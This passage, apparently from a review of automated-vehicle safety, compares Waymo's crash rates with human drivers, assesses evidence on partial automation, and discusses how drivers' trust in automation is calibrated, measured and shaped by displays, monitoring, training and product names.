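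Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, over 222 billion miles. Waymo therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's total crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but over a short distance. Some of the smaller categories are nearly uninformative. For example, the ratio for cyclist crashes was 1.19, but it was based on three crashes and had an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

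Insurance claims provide a check on safety that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the analysis found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have modern crash-avoidance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains only a small part of the difference.

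Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that occur at companies that keep their mileage private. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, across all operators, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless total, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. These shares don't measure how often crashes happen, so a company could have this pattern and still crash more often than people do.

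In rear-end crashes serious enough to be counted, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two happen equally often. Abrupt braking by automated vehicles could lower this ratio by causing more cars to hit them from behind, but Teoh and colleagues found no sign of such an increase. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars, though this reduction is uncertain because the interval just includes no difference.

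### Disputes over the comparison

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes in the United States are never reported to the police, whereas automated-vehicle companies have to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 74%.

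The choice of benchmark makes a larger difference than that. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate. They did not correct for under-reporting or weight the rate towards the busier districts. Their results still agree with Waymo's because they also excluded many minor Waymo crashes, which lowered both rates in the comparison. Even in a deliberately harsh test, which compares all the injury crashes that Waymo counts with the lower human rate, Waymo's rate is 55% lower overall and between 47% and 63% lower in each of the four cities that both sources cover. This is only a rough check because the years differ, but it suggests that the adjustments change the size of the difference and not its direction.

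Both of the main studies compared Waymo's cars with local human drivers and excluded freeways. This partly answers the objection, reported by Quartz (2026), that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, which would make a comparison with the national average unfair. Some mismatch remains. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of human crashes. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, and neither study could adjust for the time of day.

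The results also cannot be extended to roads they don't cover. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5, 2026. Six days later, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, also citing a car that tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not appear in a table of crashes.

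Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Across all operators, Jang found that 28% of the more severe crashes involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When only occupied driverless vehicles were counted, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo gives a good answer on how well the cars drive. It points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and reports that airbag crashes fell by just as much as injury crashes.

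The effect of empty running on overall road safety remains uncertain. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. Waymo argues that its service would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but the threshold depends on what each trip replaces. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, an automated taxi that replaces one mile of human driving could drive about 5.6 miles before cancelling the gain. A taxi ride that replaces a train journey saves no human driving, so every mile adds crash risk.

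One concern is that Waymo's own employees developed the methods behind its web page. They have published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, but outsiders cannot check the mileage in the same way. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators.

Those descriptions can be incomplete. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from the text, it identified only 7 of the 26 in which the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had done the striking. Many descriptions also omitted police involvement that was recorded elsewhere on the same form, so the IIHS researchers may have excluded crashes that the police attended. By their own figures, counting exactly the crashes with recorded police involvement would have raised their total for all companies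 from 159 to about 180. A similar increase for Waymo alone would move its ratio from 0.32 to 0.36, which is well within the published interval.

Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised a different objection with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be poor evidence of how safe its current cars are. More than a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026, so the total is fairly recent, but it could still hide one bad release. Reimer also thinks that being somewhat safer than people will not be enough as fleets expand, which is more a question of public consent than of measurement.

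Data on deaths remain limited. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of producing none. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample was therefore weak evidence of greater safety. Waymo still publishes no separate result for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough in its current areas to detect a difference.

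### The record of partial automation

The evidence on Level 2 systems in private cars is older and much less favourable. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, studied insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars in 2021. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same crash-avoidance features had 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Adding partial automation to the BMWs brought no measurable further reduction either.

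Claims data do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, so low-speed crashes in town could have masked a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024) looked for such a benefit in *Convenience or safety system?*, using police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and odometer readings from the same models. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent, and separated freeways and similar roads from slower streets.

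Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system, had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for those with emergency braking alone. Something other than the system, in the cars or their owners, must have produced at least part of this advantage, because it was just as large on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom have had the system on. Headlights may have contributed, since cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

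Cicchino found no convincing evidence of a safety benefit. Two other studies she reviewed support this conclusion. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in freeway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the company's Super Cruise system. Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates to account for drivers using Autopilot mostly on freeways, which narrowed the gap Tesla had reported between driving with and without it.

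Partial automation may still have benefits that this evidence does not show. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when it was on. If a system cut crashes by 20% but drivers used it for only a quarter of their freeway miles, the cars would show a 5% reduction, which such a study could easily miss. The break-even formula also allows for a system that makes careful drivers safer and careless ones less safe, and the two effects could cancel out. A study of equipped cars cannot distinguish that outcome from a system that has no effect on anyone. The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform better.

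### Does risk peak at Levels 2 and 3?

Many researchers suspect that the middle of SAE's scale is the most dangerous, because a person who only supervises pays less attention than one who drives. In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Das and Mostafa (2026) make the more general claim that risk follows an inverted U, rising sharply between Levels 1 and 2, reaching a "risk apex" at Levels 2 and 3, and dropping at Level 4, where the system no longer needs a human as its fallback.

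The evidence comes from a narrative review, in which the reviewers interpret the literature without combining its numbers statistically. They chose 101 documents from 1,599 search results. About two-thirds were peer-reviewed articles, and the rest were books, reports, news stories and other material. They coded each document for the level of automation, the human's role, the main human-factor risk and the effect on the transport system. They added four case studies, including Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's early service in Phoenix.

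Das and Mostafa make a good case that drivers respond more slowly when they are supervising automation. They cite studies in which alert drivers with little or no automation began an emergency manoeuvre in under a second, while people supervising Level 2 or 3 systems took between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds to take over. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 29 metres in a second, so such a delay could matter. They also report that attention can fade within the first 15 to 30 minutes.

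A slower driver response does not necessarily mean more crashes, because emergencies might be rarer with the system on, or automatic braking might deal with some of them before the driver reacts. The curve in Das and Mostafa is conceptual and is not based on crashes per mile at any level of automation. They are also unclear about what it measures. In some places they describe human-factor risk, which would naturally fall at Level 4 because no human is driving. Elsewhere they apply the same shape to the safety of the whole transport system, which is a much stronger claim.

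Measured crash rates do not match the curve either. The studies of Nissan, BMW and General Motors cars found neither a clear benefit nor an increase in risk at Level 2. Waymo's record is consistent with low risk at Level 4. There is hardly any data for Level 3 because cars with such systems are very rare, according to IIHS. The curve also groups Levels 2 and 3 under one peak, even though drivers must supervise a Level 2 system but only stand by to take over from a Level 3 system.

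Counting crash reports by automation level would not show which level is safer. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) sorted such reports into clusters and found that the Level 2 crashes mostly involved Teslas, which averaged 45 miles per hour in one cluster, while the Level 4 vehicles were moving very slowly. The two kinds of vehicle were on different roads in different traffic, and Tesla's large number of reports also reflects how many of its cars are in use.

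A fair test would compare crashes per mile with the automation on and off, using the same drivers, cars and roads. A higher rate with a Level 2 system on would be the first direct support for the rising side of the curve. Level 3 would need a separate comparison, with far more Level 3 cars on the road than there are now.

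## How much users trust automated vehicles, and how much they should

A partially automated system makes driving safer only if its drivers rarely misuse it, and misuse depends partly on trust. The right amount of trust depends on the system, the road and the weather.

### Trust, reliance and related ideas

Most researchers in this field follow Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) in treating trust, whether in a person or a machine, as an attitude that matters when there is something to lose. Someone trying out lane centring in an empty car park has little to lose, and so hardly needs trust.

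Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention may lead to reliance, which is observable behaviour. For example, a driver might read that a car steers well in rain, feel comfortable leaving the steering to it, plan to use the automated steering on the way home and then switch it on. People do not always rely on a system they trust. They may have no time to switch it on, or may find that it takes more effort than it saves. Drivers who doubt their own ability may also rely on a system they trust only moderately.

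Confidence is an expectation about what a system will do, and an accurate expectation does not always produce trust. A driver may distrust a car because they are confident it will brake for every shadow. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, therefore define trust to include a benefit to the driver. Acceptance also depends on factors such as price and comfort.

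A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs, and users' trust can be far above or below that. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew trusted a faulty navigation system. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Matching trust to the system

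Calibrated trust can be right on average but wrong at a particular moment, so Lee and See add two properties to calibration.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system handles 99% of difficult situations on motorways but only 60% in towns. A driver who expects it to handle 85% on motorways and 80% in towns knows that it performs better on motorways but greatly underestimates the difference.

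Specificity is how closely trust varies with the part of the system in question and with changes in the system's performance. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the car to keep its lane but not to stop for a parked lorry. With high temporal specificity, the same driver would trust the car less as soon as heavy rain began.

Trust also has several origins. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes an influential account by Hoff and Bashir (2015), who divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and how capable the person feels. Learned trust comes from what people have heard about a system and then from using it. The 2023 paper criticises the account because situational and learned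 trust overlap. Each event on the road affects the driver's trust at that moment and adds to what the driver has learned.

People who trust readily are not necessarily poor at supervising automation. In an experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's performance, although they say this needs more research.

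Well-calibrated trust is not enough to make a system safe or useful. Carsten and Martens note that very low trust in a very unreliable system can be perfectly calibrated. They add that too little trust might help road safety, because a wary driver stays attentive and ready to take over. But that driver may also leave a useful system switched off.

Matching trust to capability requires care with partial automation, because drivers have to supervise even a highly reliable system. If a system handles 99.9% of situations, a driver who watches the road only 0.1% of the time will miss nearly all its failures. A Level 2 driver should trust the system enough to use it where it works well, but watch the road as closely as if the system might fail at any moment.

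### Two different roles

What trust affects, and what happens when it is misplaced, depends on the person's job in the vehicle.

| Role | What trust affects | Too much trust | Too little trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising a Level 2 system | How closely the driver watches the road | The driver misses a failure | The driver leaves the system off or overrides it needlessly |
| User of a Level 3 system | How absorbed the user becomes in something else | The user takes over late or not at all | The user keeps watching the road and gains little |
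| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Whether to ride | The passenger rides with an unsafe operator | The passenger travels another way, which may be more dangerous |

*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that overtrust matters less at Levels 4 and 5, where the main risk is that people will not use a good system. This is right about misuse, since a passenger does not have to supervise the vehicle. But the argument assumes that the fleet is safe. A passenger who wrongly trusts a dangerous operator has no good way to correct the mistake during the ride.

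Passengers also learn little about safety from their own trips. Someone who travels 1,000 miles a year in cars with Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles has about a 0.07% chance of being in such a crash. At Waymo's estimate of the human rate, the chance is about 0.4%, so more than 99% of these passengers would avoid an injury crash that year in either case. Passengers can tell from a smooth ride that the car is comfortable, but they need published crash records and competent regulators to judge its safety. Lee and See similarly argue that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing the individual's ability.

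### Why better automation can make supervision harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before partially automated cars went on sale. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. Those remaining tasks usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong, and automation makes both harder.

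Monitoring is difficult because little happens. Bainbridge, citing earlier laboratory research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention to an uneventful source of information for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

Taking over from automation requires practice and an understanding of the current situation. Manual skills fade without use. Plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time to prepare this way. People also tend to be asked to take over when conditions are already abnormal, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene,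 may require the greatest investment in training.

A more reliable system can be safer even if people supervise it less well. As an invented example, suppose a system needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of these events, which leads to one crash every 100,000 miles. An improved system needs the driver only once every 10,000 miles. If the driver misses 5% of the events, crashes fall to one every 200,000 miles. If the driver misses 20%, they rise to one every 50,000. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies, and better automation makes driving more dangerous, only when the share of failures that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

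Research on cars supports the argument that supervision gets worse. In studies reviewed by Carsten and Martens, drivers using adaptive cruise control spent up to three times as much effort on other activities, and those using highly automated driving looked at the road 30% to 70% less. Some fell asleep on test tracks despite warnings that the system might fail. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers supervising the system began their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and had less time left before a collision.

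Industrial operators can sometimes pause a process while they work out what has happened, but a driver on a motorway usually cannot. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. By that reasoning, a car should not depend on a supervising driver to handle failures that develop this quickly.

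### Seeing a hazard without reacting

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three experiments by Volvo Cars with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to respond to themselves.

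The researchers had instructed drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After the automation had performed well for half an hour, some drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. Drivers on public roads may behave differently, since they have more to lose than participants on a test track. The experiments also staged only one unusual conflict, so 28% is not an estimate of how often supervising drivers crash. They do show that a driver can watch the road and hold the wheel without supervising effectively.

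In another experiment, forty people read an introduction that either raised or lowered their trust, then took a simulated 17-minute motorway drive in a Level 3 car, with another task to do between traffic situations. People who reported more trust spent less time looking at the road or the instruments and more time on the task. In the one situation where they had to take over to avoid a collision, the group given the trust-raising introduction took 1.15 seconds longer on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 32 metres in that time. Six people in this group hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

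If the two groups were equal in size, a difference in collisions at least this large would arise by chance about once in 50 experiments. This is fairly good evidence that an introduction can affect safety through trust, though six collisions are too few to estimate the effect precisely. However, in two situations where taking over was optional, the trusting group reportedly had 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the system. Higher trust was associated with less attention to the road, but not with a general reluctance to intervene.

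### How much time people need to take over

A Level 3 system requests a takeover, so its user does not have to notice every problem alone. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that earlier research suggested about seven seconds of warning might be enough, while the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping requires at least ten. In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and about 361 metres at the current maximum of 130 km/h.

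Hua and colleagues find no takeover time that is safe in every case. Ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but it may be too short after a deeply absorbing one or when an obstacle appears suddenly. Average times also don't show how slowly some drivers respond. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, collects studies in which drivers using partial automation took between 1.2 and 15 seconds to respond to emergencies. Drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so those with their hands back on the wheel had not necessarily regained full control.

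These times apply only to users who are awake and in the driver's seat. Hua and colleagues cite research on Level 3 misuse that documented people sleeping, leaving the seat or driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. A longer warning, which helps someone who is reading, may not help someone who has moved to the back seat.

### How trust changes with use

Trust tends to rise quickly when nothing goes wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months using adaptive cruise control. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They had read about the system's limits in the owner's manual, but their understanding of how it worked no longer included the limits they had not encountered.

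When failures are rare, drivers can have good reason to call a system reliable without having learned what a failure looks like. If a system fails on average once every 10,000 miles, about 90% of people who use it for 1,000 miles will see no failure. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore proposes measuring experience by the number of different situations a driver has met. A thousand miles on the same dry motorway would count for less than a shorter distance in varied conditions.

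Early experience of a Level 3 car on a real motorway follows the same pattern. *Acceptance and Trust* studied 30 people who drove a Mercedes with the company's Drive Pilot system, which worked in German motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h behind another vehicle. Each person used the system about five times, for an average of 3.2 minutes each time. Mean trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and people's rating of how important their eyes were for controlling the car fell from 6.23 to 5.23.

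The study did not compare trust with the system's performance, so these changes do not show that trust became better calibrated. Less concern about watching the road may be appropriate at Level 3, where the user is allowed to look away, but it would be dangerous if drivers carried it over to a Level 2 system. Nine participants still felt they had to monitor the car. Others did not understand why it sometimes would not switch on, even when it displayed a message that the section of road was unsuitable. The participants had an unusually high affinity for technology, so other drivers might react differently.

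*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system, to show how trust develops over longer use. The researchers searched the interviews for passages about driving manoeuvres, safety and trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had done so in 22 of the 24 passages that expressed trust, but in only one of the ten that expressed a lack of it.

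Feeling safe was less closely tied to the car's performance. In 13 of 54 passages where users felt safe, the car had not behaved as they wanted. Some felt safe during poor braking because they were ready to intervene, and one kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden stops. These users showed a good form of calibrated trust, using the system while expecting errors. Others made the riskier assumption that an unexpected lane change was correct because the car drove better than they did.

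The figures may overrepresent enthusiasts because the researchers recruited users through social media. They also searched for the word "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so the two categories partly overlap.

A single bad event can reduce a driver's use of automation for some time. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver describes the car braking from 80 miles an hour to about 40 almost at once, on an interstate in perfect weather. The driver then stopped using the system entirely for about a month. Avoiding it on that road might have been sensible, but avoiding it everywhere suggests that the driver's trust had low functional and situational specificity, unless the driver had reason to think the same fault could occur anywhere.

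### A model of changing trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, modelled these changes mathematically to plan routes that take trust into account. They showed 100 people videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each person saw nine incidents, decided each time whether to take over, and rated their trust afterwards from 1 to 7.

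The model treats trust as a hidden quantity *u*. After an incident, it becomes

*u*′ = *αu* + *β* + *ε*,

where *α* controls how much of the earlier trust remains, *β* moves it up or down, and *ε* is random variation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The values of *α* and *β* depend on the type of incident, whether the car handled it safely and whether the person took over. A questionnaire measures *u* with some error, so the rating that a person gives is also partly random.

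Some invented values show how the model works. Let *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.7 after a success, and *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2 after a failure. Someone starts with a trust level of 4 and does not take over.

1. After one success, expected trust is 0.9 × 4 + 0.7 = 4.30.
2. After another success, it is 0.9 × 4.30 + 0.7 = 4.57.
3. After a failure, it is 0.8 × 4.57 + 0.2 = 3.86.

With these values, one failure more than cancels two successes. If *σ* is 0.3 at each step, the standard deviation grows to about 0.44 after the third incident, so two people with the same history could easily differ by half a point.

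Trust affects takeovers through the person's belief *b*, between 0 and 1, that the car will handle the incident. The chance that the person leaves the car in control is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the expected score for doing so. For a pedestrian, Sheng and colleagues scored success as 3 and failure as −9, so *x* = 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*). A fairly small change in belief can therefore change the decision. The chance of leaving the car in control is 14% at a belief of 0.6, 50% at 0.75 and 86% at 0.9.

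The trust-based version fitted people's decisions better than one where beliefs stayed fixed (log-likelihood of −359 versus −447, where higher is better). The formula did less well with trucks. It scored success with a truck as 1 and failure as 0, so it predicts at least a 27% chance of a takeover even when someone is certain that the car will cope. Yet none of the 22 people who later drove a simulator took over for an oncoming truck.

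A larger gap is that the study has no data on how trust falls after a crash or near-crash, because the videos excluded both for ethical reasons. The simulator results also show that trust depends on more than whether the car succeeds. On one route, average trust fell when the car approached an obstacle and then a pedestrian, although its software could handle both. People seem to have reacted to how dangerous the situation felt.

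Sheng and colleagues planned one route to suit people's changing trust and another that ignored it. Drivers on the trust-based route earned higher scores. Manual driving always scored zero and successful automated driving earned points, so the higher scores show that the route encouraged people to leave the car in control. In a less capable car, the same planning method could encourage overtrust if its estimates of the car's ability were too high.

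### Whether questionnaires measure anything useful

Many of these findings come from asking people how they feel. Zhang objects that much research measures trust only with questionnaires or laboratory experiments, without combining people's answers with their behaviour and physical responses. Someone may report moderate trust but still create danger by reading messages for a whole journey.

Trust questionnaires can help predict how much attention people pay, at least within a single experiment. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites research by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often people checked on the automation. In the experiment with two introductions, people who reported more trust likewise looked less at the road.

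Gaze alone can also mislead. In the Volvo experiments, an eye tracker would have classed the 21 drivers who crashed as attentive, and a steering wheel sensor might have done the same. Their mistaken expectation became visible only when they had to act. Studies that combine trust ratings, gaze and responses to a failure can distinguish people who are not looking from people who look but do not understand.

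Most studies in *Trust in automated vehicles* were also too short to show how an owner's trust changes over a year without a serious failure. They took place in simulators and lasted about two hours per person, which is long enough to detect an early rise in trust.

### Displays and sounds

A display can help drivers calibrate their trust by showing when the system's abilities change. Carsten and Martens criticise cars in which a steering-wheel symbol only turns from green to grey when lane centring stops working properly. A driver watching the road, as required, may easily miss this. They also consider Tesla's detailed picture of surrounding traffic better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene. It shows what the car has detected but leaves the driver to work out what it has missed, and it draws attention away from the road.

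Drivers may not know whether the automation is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups riding in a Tesla Model X, eight groups discussed problems with how the automation communicated with them. One driver believed that Autopilot was on when it was off. Even drivers who trust the system only as much as its ability warrants are not protected from this mistake.

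Giving drivers more information often increases their trust. In simulator experiments, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) found that drivers trusted and accepted the car more when it told them what it was about to do, especially through sound. But more trust may not be the right goal, since a well-calibrated display should also lower trust when the system is near its limits. Hua and colleagues recommend combining visual cues, sounds and vibrations, with warnings that grow stronger without becoming a nuisance.

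### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring is meant to correct behaviour directly. A steering-wheel sensor checks for hands, and a camera can track where the driver is looking. The Volvo experiments show that reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, which should reduce the most obvious kinds of misuse. They also show that a driver who is watching the road and holding the wheel may still fail to act.

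Paid supervisors can fail too. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area in 2018 while its backup driver was watching television on a phone. Good monitoring might have detected this distraction. Mind-wandering is harder to detect, and *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that it often happens unintentionally during monotonous supervision.

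False alarms can make monitoring less effective, because drivers who receive many unjustified warnings may start ignoring the justified ones. Tesla users in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of warnings to put their hands on the wheel when they were already holding it. One said the system disengaged because it had not detected a resting hand.

A more radical design reverses the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the person is distracted. De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, investigated versions of this design in a simulator with 91 participants. One proposal was not to announce when the backup was active, so that drivers would not start relying on it. The design spares people from watching a machine for hours, but it also gives up much of the comfort that people buy partial automation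 for.

### Training and experience

Instructing drivers has had mixed results. In the simulator, drivers given the introduction that lowered trust took over faster and had no collisions, but clear instructions did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track. These results are compatible because the simulator experiment compared two introductions, while the track experiments tested whether instructions were enough. Telling drivers about a system's limits can change how closely they pay attention, but some will still fail to connect a general warning with the object in front of them.

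Drivers should learn an automated car's limits better by practising with them than by reading a list in a manual. Bainbridge argued that people would understand and remember little of theoretical instruction without practical exercises. A simulator can safely present many rare failures in a short time, but nobody can rehearse every fault, so the training should teach a general way of responding to surprises. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats recovering from a malfunction as part of calibrating trust. A driver who has noticed an error and regained control has learned about both the car and their own ability to cope.

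### Misleading product names

People form expectations before their first drive, and a product's name can influence those expectations. Banks and colleagues argue that "Autopilot" suggests a fully autonomous car, although Tesla used the name for a system that needed constant supervision. They also repeat a researcher's account that a Tesla service representative told her the automation was 100% reliable.

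In May 2016 a Tesla driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. Investigators found that the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Banks and colleagues infer that he drove mostly without hands, though steering-wheel sensors can miss a light touch. The car had displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel. Carsten and Martens say that the name "Autopilot" may have contributed to the circumstances of the crash. Their caution is justified, because one crash is not enough to separate the effect of the name from that of weeks of trouble-free driving.

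In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge ruled against the company, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted that finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so the suspension never took effect. The case depended on what the terms would lead a buyer to believe, so the DMV did not have to prove that they had caused a crash.

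## Whether trust decides who uses automated vehicles

Trust affects how closely drivers supervise a partially automated car, and many researchers expect it to decide whether people use automated vehicles at all. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ayoub, Yang and Zhou, 2020) cites earlier work which concluded that the main barriers to adoption are psychological rather than technological, and that trust is probably the most critical.

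1. People who trust automated vehicles more have a stronger intention to use them.
2. People who intend to use them go on to do so.
3. Low trust is therefore the main barrier to adoption.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because trust could matter a little while price, or the lack of any service nearby, matters much more.

### Acceptance models and their coefficients

Most of the evidence for step 1 comes from acceptance models, which explain people's use of a technology by their beliefs about it. Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model (TAM) in the 1980s to study office software. In TAM, people who find a system useful and easy to use form a favourable attitude towards it, which leads to an intention to use it. Its successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), has four main factors:

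- Performance expectancy is how useful people expect the technology to be.
- Effort expectancy is how easy they expect it to be to learn and use.
- Social influence is how far they think that people important to them would approve.
- Facilitating conditions are the knowledge, help and equipment they expect to have.

UTAUT2, a later version for consumers, adds enjoyment, value for money and habit. These models did not originally include trust, so researchers who study automated vehicles often add it. Huang (2023), *Psychological factors affecting potential users' intention to use autonomous vehicles*, added trust to TAM and found a direct link between trust and intention to use the vehicles among 232 people.

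Researchers usually test such models with structural equation modelling. They can't observe a belief such as perceived usefulness directly, so they infer it from people's ratings of several related statements, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. They then estimate how strongly each belief is linked to intention when the other beliefs stay the same. The result is a path coefficient, normally expressed in standard deviations so that beliefs measured on different scales can be compared.

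Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, applied UTAUT2 to survey answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, who had read a description of a Level 3 car. Without some small terms for age, gender and experience, the main equation was

intention = 0.382 × usefulness + 0.331 × social influence + 0.185 × enjoyment + 0.054 × ease of use + 0.028 × facilitating conditions + error.

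If two drivers are alike in everything else the equation includes, but one rates the car's usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that driver's intention will be 0.382 standard deviations higher. That is roughly the distance from the middle of the sample to the 65th percentile. It does not mean that the driver is 38% more likely to buy the car.

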